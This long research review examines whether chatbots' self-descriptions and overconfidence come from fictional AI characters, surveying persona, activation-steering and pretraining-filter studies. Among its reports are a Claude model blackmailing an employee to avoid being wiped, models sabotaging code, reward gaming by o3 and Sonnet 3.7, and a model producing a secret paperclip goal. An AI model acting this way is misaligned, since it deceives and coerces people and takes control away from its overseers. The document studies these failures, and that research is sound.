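If the reply in the example is "I don't know", the three products are 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. They add up to 0.34, and dividing each by 0.34 gives the new weights. For a confident answer, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4.

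| Character | Starting weight | After one "I don't know" | After one confident answer | After five confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing computer | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Human expert | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Cautious software | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The model's own chance of saying "I don't know" to the next such question also changes, from 34% at the start to 45% after one example of "I don't know" and 14% after five confident answers.

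With these numbers, an "I don't know" is much stronger evidence than a confident answer. It makes the all-knowing computer six times less likely relative to the expert, and it takes about six confident answers to undo that. A developer could rule out the computer with fairly few examples, as long as the training included some questions that the Assistant should decline to answer.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. All three characters would answer an easy question confidently, so training on it barely changes the weights. But no human expert can confidently answer hard questions in law, organic chemistry and medieval Welsh poetry, while an all-knowing computer can. Training a model to answer hard questions in every field might therefore teach it that the Assistant is the kind of character who knows everything, even if all the answers in the training data are right. This is an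 inference from the strict version of the theory, not an experimental finding, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Evidence that stories about AI are among the sources

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal that broke off before naming the goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and planned how to avoid the subject. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock figure in accounts of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They think the model, having to give an AI character a secret goal, took one from the AI characters in its pretraining text.

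The researchers' opening words had already given Claude a secret, so this shows what material the model drew on to continue them, not that Claude wants paperclips. The model need not have got the paperclip machine from fiction, since it began as a philosopher's thought experiment and essays on AI risk mention it often. In the answer it then gave the user, Claude modestly described itself as willing to admit uncertainty. The reply therefore combined a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI with the manner of a careful assistant. If the model can take a goal from such stories without their tone, then finding one trait from fiction is weak evidence that it also took on the characters' certainty.

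Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, but give no figures for how often this happens.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder can break down into "features" that tend to become active when a particular concept comes up. Templeton and others (2024) found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, were commonly active during ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant. The model was therefore using some of the same features for the Assistant as for Alexa and game characters. But neither is much like HAL, since Alexa often told people that it didn't know the answer and game characters mostly repeat a few stock lines.

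An active feature may also have no effect on what the model writes. The researchers tested this for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm by strengthening the feature for each, and the Assistant showed more of that trait. A similar experiment could strengthen or suppress the features for fictional computers and measure whether the model's claims about itself change.

The influence of human characters is at least as clear. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Other models have claimed to own a laptop or to be wearing a blazer, and research on the "Assistant Axis" places the Assistant near helpful human professionals. Shanahan and colleagues expected that a chatbot would not play a human if it was told to act as a language model and had been trained on accurate descriptions of what that means. The sugar answer suggests that they were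 too optimistic.

### What the theory predicts about overstatement

The theory doesn't predict which character will influence the assistant most. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so they expect it to draw on AI characters. That makes the all-knowing computer and the cautious software more likely sources of its traits than the human expert, although the sugar answer shows that the assistant still has human traits. Even a model that drew heavily on fictional computers could learn modesty from some of them, such as Multivac.

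The characters should differ in the mistakes they make. The table below lists the mistakes expected from each, using the apologetic manner of earlier chatbots to represent the cautious software.

| Situation | All-knowing computer | Human expert | Apologetic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is beyond its knowledge | Answers as flatly as ever | Hedges outside its own field | Disclaims knowledge, even some that it has |
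| It makes a false claim about access | Claims sensors, archives or live data | Claims a watch, or a memory of reading something | Denies having a tool that it does have |
| A user wrongly disputes a correct answer | Stands firm and blames human error | Asks for the user's reasons | Apologises and gives in |

The Tokyo chatbot's first reply fits the column for either the computer or the human expert, and its second fits the column for the apologetic chatbot. This is consistent with Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which a chatbot never commits to a single character and instead keeps a range of them open, which narrows or shifts as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player gives up and has the chatbot regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also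 fits all its earlier answers. Once the user in the Tokyo exchange had objected, the most likely character to speak next was one who apologises.

The most useful evidence of whether a model is imitating a fictional computer or a human expert would be what it falsely claims to have. Claiming to wear a blazer points to the human expert. Claiming to have a live data feed is weaker evidence for the computer, because some chatbots do have live search and the model may just be confused about which product it is running in.

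Some overstatements may come from the model's ignorance rather than from the character it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. The researchers think the second explanation often applies to strange errors by chatbots, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". A false claim to know the time could be an error of the same kind. If telling the model exactly which tools it has stops the false claims, ignorance was probably the cause.

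The theory also applies to training a model to misdescribe itself. A developer who wants to keep a system prompt secret could train the model either to deny knowing of one or to say that it can't share it. Marks and colleagues predict that training the denial would make the Assistant character more willing to lie, and they recommend the second reply. By the same reasoning, it would be risky to train a model to say that its knowledge is continuously updated, as xAI's prompts once instructed Grok to say. The model might learn not only that false claim but also a general willingness to make convenient claims about itself.

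Fiction seldom shows some of the traits an assistant would need to copy to describe itself accurately. Marks and colleagues give as examples comfort with lacking a lasting memory and real uncertainty about one's own nature. They suggest writing new stories about AIs that behave well and adding them to the training text. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to the training text shifted an assistant's behaviour in the same direction, but this doesn't show that it would also change a model's statements about its own knowledge.

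### Doubts about how much the theory explains

One objection is that the theory is too easy to fit to results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model trained on such code had stayed harmless, someone could have counted that as support too. A reasonable answer is that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, and the theory predicts only that malice should become more common than before, which it did. The objection still applies to overstatement, because a believer in the theory could use HAL to explain a boastful chatbot and Alexa to explain a timid one. Researchers would need to say in advance which they expect.

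In Anthropic's short summary of the theory, Marks and colleagues say they are confident that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will stay accurate as post-training grows. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, it is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the "router" view, which lies between these, post-training builds a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

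The router could produce false claims even if no character is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob, whose denial would be honest. Conversely, if training rewards whatever keeps users talking, and users like confident answers, the model might switch to an all-knowing character whenever a question is hard.

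Experiments so far show that post-training changes more than the text a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a probability problem or write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the result that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model mostly stayed near an even split. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Other researchers have found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Some of these features relate to how a model responds to false information, which could matter for honesty.

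Some critics think that reinforcement learning (training by reward) will increasingly distort the Assistant instead of selecting a character from the training text. A model trained heavily to complete tasks might still describe itself as honest but use the word more narrowly. For instance, it might not count a statement as dishonest if it isn't sure whether the statement is true. Such a model would overstate its certainty without resembling any character in its training text. One commenter on *the void* argues that this kind of pressure is already visible, citing OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as models that learned to game their rewards.

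Researchers could distinguish these two explanations of overconfidence by checking what else changes. If training has selected the character of an all-knowing computer, overconfidence should appear together with that character's other habits, such as a level tone and a refusal to accept correction. If rewards have distorted the Assistant, overconfidence should appear mainly on the kinds of task where training rewarded it, and the rest of the character might not change.

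The evidence for and against the theory is currently mostly impressions. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist finds that assistants' characters become less coherent as models become more capable. Marks and colleagues write that they did not notice the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

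Commenters also disagree about how much the pretraining text matters after post-training. In a comment on *the void*, evhub imagines a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More text about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits", or about a factor of four. evhub argues that post-training shifts the odds far more, so it would decide the outcome. In the worked example, a single "I don't know" shifts the odds between the computer and the expert by a factor of six, which would more than cancel a fourfold increase in stories about all-knowing computers. Another commenter replies that real training may be far from this tidy updating of probabilities, and thinks evhub's argument at best halves the worry.

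Post-training can also only distinguish between characters that behave differently on its examples. If none of those examples includes a question about the time, they fit a computer that would invent an answer just as well as one that would admit it has no clock. Which one the user gets may then depend on the pretraining text.

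## Where self-descriptions enter during training

A chatbot's statements about itself could come from its pretraining text or from the example dialogues used in post-training. Commercial developers rarely publish either, but a few research groups release both, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used two model families released this way to find out when a model starts to speak as an AI. The models learned to write about talking machines during pretraining, and one of them then learned to speak as a machine by default from a much smaller set of example dialogues.

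### Forty items for unfinished models

The older family, Pythia, learned from the Pile, a text collection that dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. The base model of the newer family, OLMo 2, learned from four trillion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word), including chatbot transcripts. Šekrst ran the same forty items on 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model and 32 of an OLMo 2 base model, then on the OLMo model after each stage of post-training. Šekrst settled the items before the first full run and did not change them afterwards, even when they gave unexpected results.

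A base model can't hold a conversation, so most of the items are openings for it to continue or sentences whose probability Šekrst measured. One group consists of ten questions, mostly about inner life, such as "Are you conscious?". Each appears in five settings:

- a plain question and answer
- a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question
- a quotation of the matching claim, such as "I am conscious", followed by "was generated by"
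- a report that someone asked "the model"
- the question again, after a statement that the model has no inner life whatsoever

Šekrst collected 25 continuations for each combination, or 1,250 per checkpoint. Eight further items are chat questions, which only the post-trained versions received.

Only a few of the ten questions, such as whether the model remembers previous conversations or understands what it reads, concern what it can do. The study is therefore good evidence of when a model learns to talk about itself as a machine, but only indirect evidence about claims that overstate its abilities.

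### From writing about chatbots to speaking as one

The Pythia model wrote as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. When the text included the question "Are you conscious?", the model usually wrote the reply as a human speaker's, such as an interviewee answering a reporter.

The OLMo base model wrote in the voice of an AI in 765 of 40,000 completions, and 74% of those followed an opening that was a story about a chatbot. The model could write lines for a fictional machine, but in the plain question-and-answer setting it answered as an AI only 0.8% of the time. The AI voice was absent after one billion training tokens and present by 147 billion, but it did not become more common over the rest of the four trillion.

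Šekrst measured the change by dividing the number of continuations in which the model speaks as an AI by the number that mention an AI in the third person ("the chatbot replied"). This ratio was 0.065 across the OLMo base checkpoints, or about one first-person case for every fifteen in the third person, and 1.95 in the finished assistant.

This fits the persona selection model fairly well, since the talking machine was already available as a character before post-training made it the default speaker, but it doesn't show what kind of talking machine that character was. In the story setting, the last main checkpoint of the base model denied having an inner life in 134 of 250 continuations and claimed to have one in another 60. Šekrst sorted the replies by matching words such as "yes" and "no", so these figures are rough, but the model's fictional chatbots don't seem to have been especially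 boastful. Whether they claimed to know everything would be more useful here, and someone could check by reading the several hundred continuations from the story setting, all of which Šekrst has published.

### What the training text contains

Šekrst also counted phrases in four collections of text. Two of them, the Pile and Dolma, are for pretraining. Dolma stands in for OLMo's actual pretraining text and may differ from it somewhat. The other two are for post-training. One holds the example dialogues, and the other holds pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, that show the model which kind of answer to give. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

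| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the example dialogues, a collection about 4,000 times smaller. Šekrst had expected the newer pretraining text to teach the base model to deny having feelings, as chatbots do. It didn't, and the counts suggest that the phrase was far too rare in that text for the model to learn to use it regularly. The count for the preference pairs includes rejected replies, so it doesn't show that the people or programs choosing between replies favored the phrase.

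Pretraining text describes machines in the third person more often than post-training text does. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded" appear 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the two post-training collections together. News reports use the same phrases, and a novelist would write "HAL said" or "the computer replied", so this isn't a count of fiction. Šekrst searched the pretraining collections using an existing phrase index. Researchers could use the same method to count how often HAL's boast appears and how often the surrounding text mentions that HAL was wrong.

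### Disclaimers of access

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to overstatement. "I don't have time" serves as a sample of ordinary English. It is three to four times as common as "I don't have access" in the pretraining text, but in the post-training text "I don't have access" is seven to nine times as common. If a model learns to disclaim access mainly from a small collection that somebody assembled, how well it does so depends on which cases the collection covers. A model whose examples never dealt with clocks could invent a time, as the Tokyo chatbot did, without any influence from a fictional computer.

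Another of Šekrst's results complicates this. It compares how likely models are to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with each of six words: feelings, emotions, opinions, access, hands and data. Before any post-training, the OLMo base model put 96% of the probability on "access". Pythia put 94% on it, though the Pile doesn't contain the phrase "as an AI language model". "Time" wasn't an option, and of the six, "access" is probably just the one that people most often say they don't have. Training on the example dialogues reduced the share for "access" to 24%, about level with "feelings" and a little behind "opinions".

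The base model had already learned the words of the disclaimer, so later training only had to teach it the habit of speaking as the sort of thing that would use them.

A disclaimer that a model has learned as a phrase may also be false. Šekrst compares such statements to a recording of someone saying that it is raining, which is no evidence of today's weather. A statement is evidence about the speaker's state only if the state helped to produce it. Researchers cannot yet apply this test properly to consciousness, because they have no independent way to identify it. The test is easier to apply to claims about access. A researcher can connect a search tool, ask the model whether it can search, disconnect the tool and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on whether the model has the tool.

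### Contradictory answers from one model

The finished OLMo assistant gave contradictory answers about whether it was conscious. When Šekrst asked it plainly, 23 of 25 replies were no. When the question also told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. The same instruction had produced only 3 yeses in 25 after the first stage of post-training, so most of this reversal arose in later training.

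It also tended to agree with whatever claim had just appeared in the prompt. Across the ten questions, it denied having the quality asked about 59% of the time in the plain setting and 92% of the time after a statement that it had no inner life. The Tokyo chatbot may also have been agreeing with its prompt when it admitted that it had no live data.

The model rarely sounded unsure, whether it answered "yes" or "no". Šekrst classed only 12 of its 1,250 continuations as hedged, though the archive keeps just the first 300 characters of each, so any later hedges would be missing from the count. Nobody can settle the question, so a flat "no" overstates certainty as much as a flat "yes", even though it sounds more modest. The flat "no" most likely comes from the example dialogues, which contain many such answers.

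*The MASK Benchmark* counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts what the model believes. A model that contradicts itself when the question is reworded may have no settled belief about itself, so it is hard to call the model dishonest in this sense.

To see how the model describes itself when nobody asks what it is, Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry "as yourself, about today". In 24 of 25 entries the model described a human life, with walks by a river, birdsong on waking and a jog in the park. Only one entry contained any AI vocabulary. If the model had built its self-model around a fictional computer, these entries would have been a natural place for it to appear.

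A more mundane explanation is that people write diaries, so diary text describes people's days. Šekrst accepts this, but argues that the same reasoning must then apply to the denials, since assistant dialogues usually contain text like "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". Even when asked for the diary of a *fictional* AI, the model wrote about an AI's day in only 12 of 25 entries, and most of the rest described a human's day.

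The chat template had a larger effect than any rewording of the questions. Šekrst ran the post-trained versions again without its hidden markers. The finished assistant then spoke as an AI in 5% of continuations, down from 34%, and the ratio of first-person to third-person AI talk fell from 1.95 to 0.17. That is still about three times the level of the final base model, so post-training had changed something besides the response to the markers, but most of the change appeared only when they were present. In the plain setting, the model also went back to claiming an inner life about as often as the base model had. (Text without markers is unfamiliar to a chat model, which may account for part of the drop. The template also affects how confident a model is, which is a separate matter.)

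All of this evidence comes from models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Commercial chatbots are far larger and go through much more post-training, and Šekrst knew of no study testing whether one would write its diary as an AI without a hint. But the general pattern of denial does extend to large models. Šekrst cites a study by DeTure that found it across 115 models from more than 25 providers.

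### The Assistant's neighbours

A different way to find out which characters a model draws on is to look at its internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with three larger open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in each role. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, called activations, and Lu and colleagues averaged these over each role's answers. They did the same for answers in the model's ordinary voice. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

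$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model uses its ordinary voice, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average when it is fully playing role *r*, and *R* is the number of such roles. The further a reply's activations lie along the resulting direction *v*, the more the model is in its usual character.

The researchers also searched for the dimension along which the roles differ most, without specifying which voice was the Assistant's. This dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

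The base version of Gemma has a similar dimension. When Lu and colleagues fed it the chat version's answers, its activations for each role almost exactly matched the chat version's. The match is less surprising because both versions were processing the same text, but it does show that the base model already distinguished between these characters.

In a stronger test, Lu and colleagues steered base models, pushing their activations towards the Assistant end as the models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires the idea of being an AI later, in post-training. Šekrst's phrase counts also support this conclusion.

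This is probably the best evidence against fictional computers as the main source of the Assistant, but the final sorting of the "My job is to" completions had no category for machines among its ten, which included coaching, medicine and religion. A completion in which a computer described its purpose would have gone under "other". The researchers chose the categories after looking at summaries of the completions, so such completions can't have been very common, but nobody reports how many there were.

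The Assistant is also less distinct in some languages than in others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a similar direction for each language and compared it with the English one. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little, where the direction was also about half as long. If other characters affect a chatbot's claims about itself, languages with little training text would be a good place to look for their influence.

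### Oracles, robots and computers

"Oracle" is one of the 275 roles, and Anthropic mentions it in its summary of the study, but neither account gives its position on the axis or mentions a computer among the roles. The roles do include a robot, which stands out on a lesser dimension. In Llama it is at the opposite end from idealists and evangelists, and in Qwen it is at the opposite end from caregivers and counsellors. The models therefore seem to treat robots as cold, which isn't the same as all-knowing. The Assistant is nearer the middle of that dimension.

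In one version of Gemma, the prophet is among the five roles farthest from the Assistant, and the forecaster is among the five nearest. (The paper's tables disagree about whether this is the base or the chat version.) Both claim to know the future, so the dimension seems to separate them by manner rather than by how much they claim to know. A priestess who delivers oracles in riddles would probably land near the prophet. HAL, who is calm and methodical until late in the film, might well land among the analysts. If so, a position near the Assistant end wouldn't rule out the influence of an all-knowing computer. To test for that influence, the study would have needed to include HAL or a similar character as a role.

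Across the three models, the role most similar to the default Assistant is the generalist, which one of the prompts describes as having "extensive knowledge spanning multiple disciplines and fields". This is about as close as a human character gets to the all-knowing computer. When Gemma played this role without any steering, it said that it had no lived experience but could "access and process information from a massive dataset of text and code". This overstates its access, because a language model can't consult its training text and has only what training left in its parameters. The claim suggests a machine with a library, like the *Star Trek* computer, but chatbots often describe themselves this way, and Gemma could easily have learned it from those descriptions.

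### What appears when the Assistant recedes

Steering a chat model away from the Assistant persona shows which other personas it can readily adopt. Lu and colleagues gave the models fifty roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, and asked questions like "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger gave its real name and maker. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and in the role of a nutritionist it claimed to be Dr. Elara Quinn and listed professional certifications. Both steered answers overstate the model's abilities by claiming the background of a human expert.

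Qwen mostly produced human identities, Gemma more often produced nonhuman ones, and Llama split about evenly between the two. The nonhuman group includes made-up software names such as "AccountBot". Lu and colleagues also told the program that sorted the replies to put in this group any reply that stayed in the role, didn't mention being an AI and wasn't clearly human. Some of the replies counted as nonhuman may therefore be vague rather than describe machine characters.

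Under strong steering, the models often turned theatrical and mystical. Llama, in the role of a discussion moderator, called itself a guardian of the cosmos that had watched the universe unfold. Gemma, in the role of a judge, said it was "not flesh and blood" and placed itself in "the infinite library of precedent, every writ, every plea, every verdict". A nonhuman judge with complete records is quite close to the all-knowing computer of fiction, although its language resembles a fantasy novel's more than HAL's. This judge also appeared when the researchers steered the model away from its usual Assistant character. If the ordinary Assistant overstates itself because it resembles such a machine, one would expect steering away from the Assistant to weaken the resemblance.

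Models can also drift in this direction without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in long conversations, and found that talk about coding kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. In one emotional conversation, Llama told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", as if it could remember its other users. In another conversation, the user believed that Qwen was waking up, and Qwen ended by calling the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages but stopped Qwen's activations from falling below their usual level on the axis, Qwen hedged instead. In that conversation at least, the Assistant was the more cautious character, and Qwen became overconfident as it moved away from it.

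## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to test whether text about AI shapes a model is to change the text and retrain the model. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that a model can pick up some of its behavior from characters in its training text. Nearly all of them measured harmful choices, such as blackmail, sabotage or deceiving a developer. None trained a model on stories about all-knowing computers, or about computers that make mistakes, and then measured how honest it was about itself. One experiment measured how often a model answered "I don't know", but its training text was about people and everyday mishaps.

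### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so experiments of this kind are rare.

The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, including its discussion of AI. A second model learned from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of intelligent nonhuman characters such as HAL 9000. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Two further models learned from the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1% of the total. In one set, the AI behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other it behaved well. Some of the documents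 were science fiction passages or film plot summaries, and others were written as research papers, news articles or lecture transcripts.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, a model designing its successor must choose whether the successor will pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the synthetic documents described AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they test whether what the model learned carried over to new cases.

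In the table, "near the end" means roughly the last tenth of the base model's training. The last column gives scores with a system prompt that calls the model helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training | Before post-training, scenarios like the documents | Before post-training, new scenarios | After post-training, scenarios like the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
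| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added only near the end | 6% | 4% | 14% |

Documents about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45% to 9% when the model read them throughout its training. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it only to 51%, and made no difference in the new scenarios. Random choices would score 50%, so the baseline model had only a slight preference for the good action, which the negative documents removed. The negative documents had a much clearer effect when the model read them near the end of training.

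The comparison between the baseline and the filtered model is the most informative about fiction, because the text removed from the training data is really on the web. Removing it lowered the score by 14 points. But the filter took out research papers and news reports about AI as well as stories about HAL, so the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

None of these scenarios tests how accurately a model reports what it can and can't answer. Some involve deception, but in those the model chooses between two written actions, one of which is deliberately deceiving someone. A chatbot that makes up the time in Tokyo isn't given such a choice. The effects also seem fairly narrow. On personality questionnaires, the models hardly differed in traits such as conscientiousness and extraversion, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Training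 on documents about AIs that decline to seize power might therefore do little to make a model more honest about the limits of its knowledge. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could ask the baseline and filtered versions hard factual questions and compare how confident their answers sound.

### Whether post-training removes the effect

Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where text that predicts or depicts bad behaviour by AI makes a model behave badly. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose writing on the idea helped inspire Tice and colleagues, says it is still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

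*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, makes a longer case against worrying about it and predates the results above. The group had published a scenario in which AI development goes wrong, and some readers complained that writing such things could help bring them about. The AI Futures Project replied that post-training matters far more than pretraining text. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which few people on the internet and hardly any fictional robots care about. When Claude does something Anthropic didn't intend, such as flattering users, the cause is more often what training rewarded than what the pretraining text said.

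The group also discussed the clearest experiment available to it at the time, by researchers at Anthropic. They had trained one copy of Claude on fake articles claiming that Claude constantly games the scoring of its tasks, and another on articles claiming that it never does. The first copy did game its tasks more. The AI Futures Project had two objections to drawing wider conclusions from this. The researchers had added the articles by fine-tuning, which makes them much more salient to the model than the same articles would be in the middle of a vast pretraining collection. And even simple post-training made the tendency drop sharply, as long as it dealt with behaviour at all and not just with the format of answers. (A slight increase remained in one condition, which the group acknowledges and can't explain.)

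The newer results support the point about salience. With negative documents, the model scored 67% when it read them near the end of training and 51% when it read ten times as many spread throughout. Even the spread-out documents gave heavy coverage, with nearly 3,000 for each matching test scenario. No single film or novel prompts that much writing about one decision by one machine.

The filtered model is a better test of background reading, and its results only partly support the objection. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text about AI scored 14 points worse than the filtered one. Post-training reduced that gap to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. The benefit of the positive documents survived much better, with the model trained on them scoring 9% and the baseline 34%.

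Oddly, the model trained on the negative documents throughout ended up at 21% after post-training, which is better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If the same holds for overstatement, it might be easier to train a model out of HAL's boasts when its training data includes a lot about HAL than when it includes nothing about him. But the model given the negative documents only near the end of its training stayed at 42%, so exposure to bad behaviour doesn't always help.

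It's unclear how these results would carry over to a commercial model. The study's post-training used about two million example conversations and a round of training on preferred replies, but none of the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. Its safety examples mostly dealt with users asking for dangerous help, so they did little to teach the model about deception or power. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as companies do more of it.

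I expect the group's argument to be stronger for overstatement than for misalignment. Post-training includes many factual questions and very few decisions about how to build a successor, so it has far more chances to override whatever the model picked up from fiction about answering questions.

The exception is any kind of question that the examples don't cover. A reader commented under the group's essay that the model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in those cases.

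### Blackmail, and stories as a remedy

Anthropic explains its best-known test failure in this way. In the test, a model works as an agent with access to an organisation's email. It learns that the organisation is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, an employee who could stop this, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account for the public.

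The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the model's misbehaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. The researchers think it "most likely" learned what to expect from science fiction. Anthropic was blunter elsewhere, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026).

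A related test, in which the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research, offers some evidence for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. This fits the idea that the model falls back on other AI characters when it isn't playing Claude. But safety training could also have produced this result by tying good behaviour to the name, whatever the model had read about other machines.

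To change the model's expectations, the researchers then trained a base model on new, plainly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, followed by generic chats. About 14 million tokens of these stories noticeably reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, with narration describing how the AI character set boundaries or coped with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have had the same effect.

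The success of the remedy is weak evidence about the cause. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had never encouraged it, and chats with no AI characters in a dilemma also worked. In these, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems and the assistant gave careful answers. Just 3 million tokens of these chats cut the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Using 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant simply declined to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, reduced it only to 15%. To show that science fiction was to blame, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without it and run the blackmail test again. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest to that, but it was much smaller and was given a different test.

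Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cover only a few specific scenarios, that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that they can't fully explain why the methods work. The improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, at least in a small model and with training aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but it had trained Haiku 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Two months later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

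Two side results bear more closely on what a model says about itself. The first came from teaching models about the constitution through either documents or chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant answered with the same information. The models trained on chats recalled less and made more things up. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model sees the assistant confidently state facts the model has never come across, it may learn that the assistant is a character who invents things. If they are right, post-training on true examples can teach a model to make false claims, even without any influence from fictional computers.

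The trained models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a lot about a character that shares its name without applying all of it to itself. It may apply even less of what it learns about HAL, which has a different name.

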